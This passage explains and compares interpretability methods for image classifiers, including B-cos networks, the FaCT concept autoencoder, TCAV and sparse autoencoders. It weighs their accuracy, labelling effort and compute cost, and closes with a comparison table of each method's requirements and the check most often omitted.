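Here w is a weight vector of length 1, x is the input, and B controls how much the unit's output depends on x pointing the same way as w. Suppose B is 2, w is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (4, 3). Then w · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is their product, about 4.61. Each component of x contributes half of it, because 0.6 × 4 and 0.8 × 3 are equal.

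The autoencoder sits between two layers, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction, so each class logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. Reconstruction error makes an autoencoder an imperfect explanation of an existing network, but here that error is part of the model's own calculation.

Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't measure the effect of removing a concept, because removing it also changes the weights. In the example, setting the first input to 0 lowers the output from 4.61 to 1.92, a drop of 2.69, although that input's contribution was only 2.30. The contributions are still a good guide to importance. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, the logit fell faster when they ranked the concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or the total index.

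On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. This difference doesn't include any accuracy lost by choosing a B-cos network over a standard one. FaCT took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, compared with 104 for the original B-cos network.

The researchers also saved money by starting with B-cos networks that others had trained. The hospital would have to train a B-cos version of its retinal model and then an autoencoder for each layer it wanted to explain. The researchers list 12 combinations of autoencoder settings per layer, so finding a good one can take several attempts.

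Building a model this way doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In a study with 38 volunteers, FaCT's concepts were easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own channels, but some still got low ratings. The study covered 200 of FaCT's concepts, while each explained layer had 8,192 or 16,384. With FaCT, a doctor also can't decide beforehand that "aneurysm" should be one of the concepts.

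### The price of checking

The 1,200 pictures for TCAV provide only one set per concept. A more convincing study would use about ten separate sets per concept, or 12,000 pictures in total. Labelling them at five seconds each would take about 17 hours if every candidate showed the right sign. But if each sign appears in only one photograph out of 50, a doctor would have to look through about 30,000 photographs to find 600 examples of it. That is the size of the training set, so TCAV would lose most of its labelling advantage over a concept bottleneck model.

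Control networks with random parameters need no new labels and no training, but the analyst needs at least 20 of them. Models with planted ground truth are different, because someone has to train them. The minimum is probably two, one that relies on a known shortcut and one that doesn't. Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 for each type of shortcut. For the earlier example with 20 concepts and 5 layers, the totals are:

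| Analysis | Labelled concept pictures | Forward runs | CAVs | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set per concept | 1,200 | 31,300 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Ten sets per concept | 12,000 | 42,100 | 500,000 | 0 |
| One set, plus 20 random networks | 1,200 | 657,300 | 1,050,000 | 0 |
| One set, plus 2 networks with known behaviour | 1,200 | 93,900 | 150,000 | 2 |

For comparison, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures for 90 rounds takes about 115 million forward runs and as many backward runs. The random-network controls need less than 1% as many forward runs, so there is little excuse for omitting them, especially now that FastCAV has made the vectors quick to compute. Training two planted networks of that size would take about 230 million forward runs. An analyst could use smaller networks or rely on someone else's planted tests, but a method that works on those networks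 may not work on the hospital's network.

The controls take much more compute for a sparse autoencoder, because you have to train a new one for each random network. At Gemma Scope's speed, training 20 autoencoders for a single layer would take about 20 days on eight chips. The controls are still hard to do without, because the usual automated scores can't replace this comparison (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

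Post hoc methods take little work when the analyst already has a model, a few concepts in mind and easily available examples. TCAV then takes far less work than building a new model, even with random-network controls. This is much less true when the concepts are rare, when only specialists can label them, or when the analyst needs models with known behaviour. Interpretable models need checks too, although FaCT's contributions are known to add up to the output.

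The table compares the main methods. Its last column is a judgement based on the weaknesses that researchers have found in published work, not on a count of papers.

| Method | Access | Data | Computation | Freedom to define concepts | Check most often omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Queries | Rows with correct outcomes | One prediction per row, feature and repeat | None, only the model's inputs | Whether the shuffled rows could occur |
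| SAGE | Queries that return scores | Rows with correct outcomes | Often several times more, even with sampling | None, only the model's inputs | Whether the choice of filled-in values changes the ranking |
| Surrogate tree | Queries | Unlabelled inputs | Many queries for each split | None, only the model's inputs | Agreement with the model within subgroups |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | About 60 pictures per concept, plus random and class pictures | One vector per concept, layer and run | Any concept with examples | Repeating the test with fresh concept sets |
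| CRAFT | Activations, and the ability to change them | Unlabelled pictures of each class | A factorisation per class, then many runs per picture | None in advance | Whether the names hold for other pictures |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Large amounts of unlabelled data | From one modest training run to a fifth of GPT-3's training | None in advance | The same method on random networks |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Activations | Concept examples and labelled task data | One vector per concept and a new classifier | Any concept with examples or a description | Comparison with random concepts |
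| FaCT | Control over the model's design | Training data without concept labels | Training a B-cos network and its autoencoders | None in advance | Whether people understand most of the concepts |
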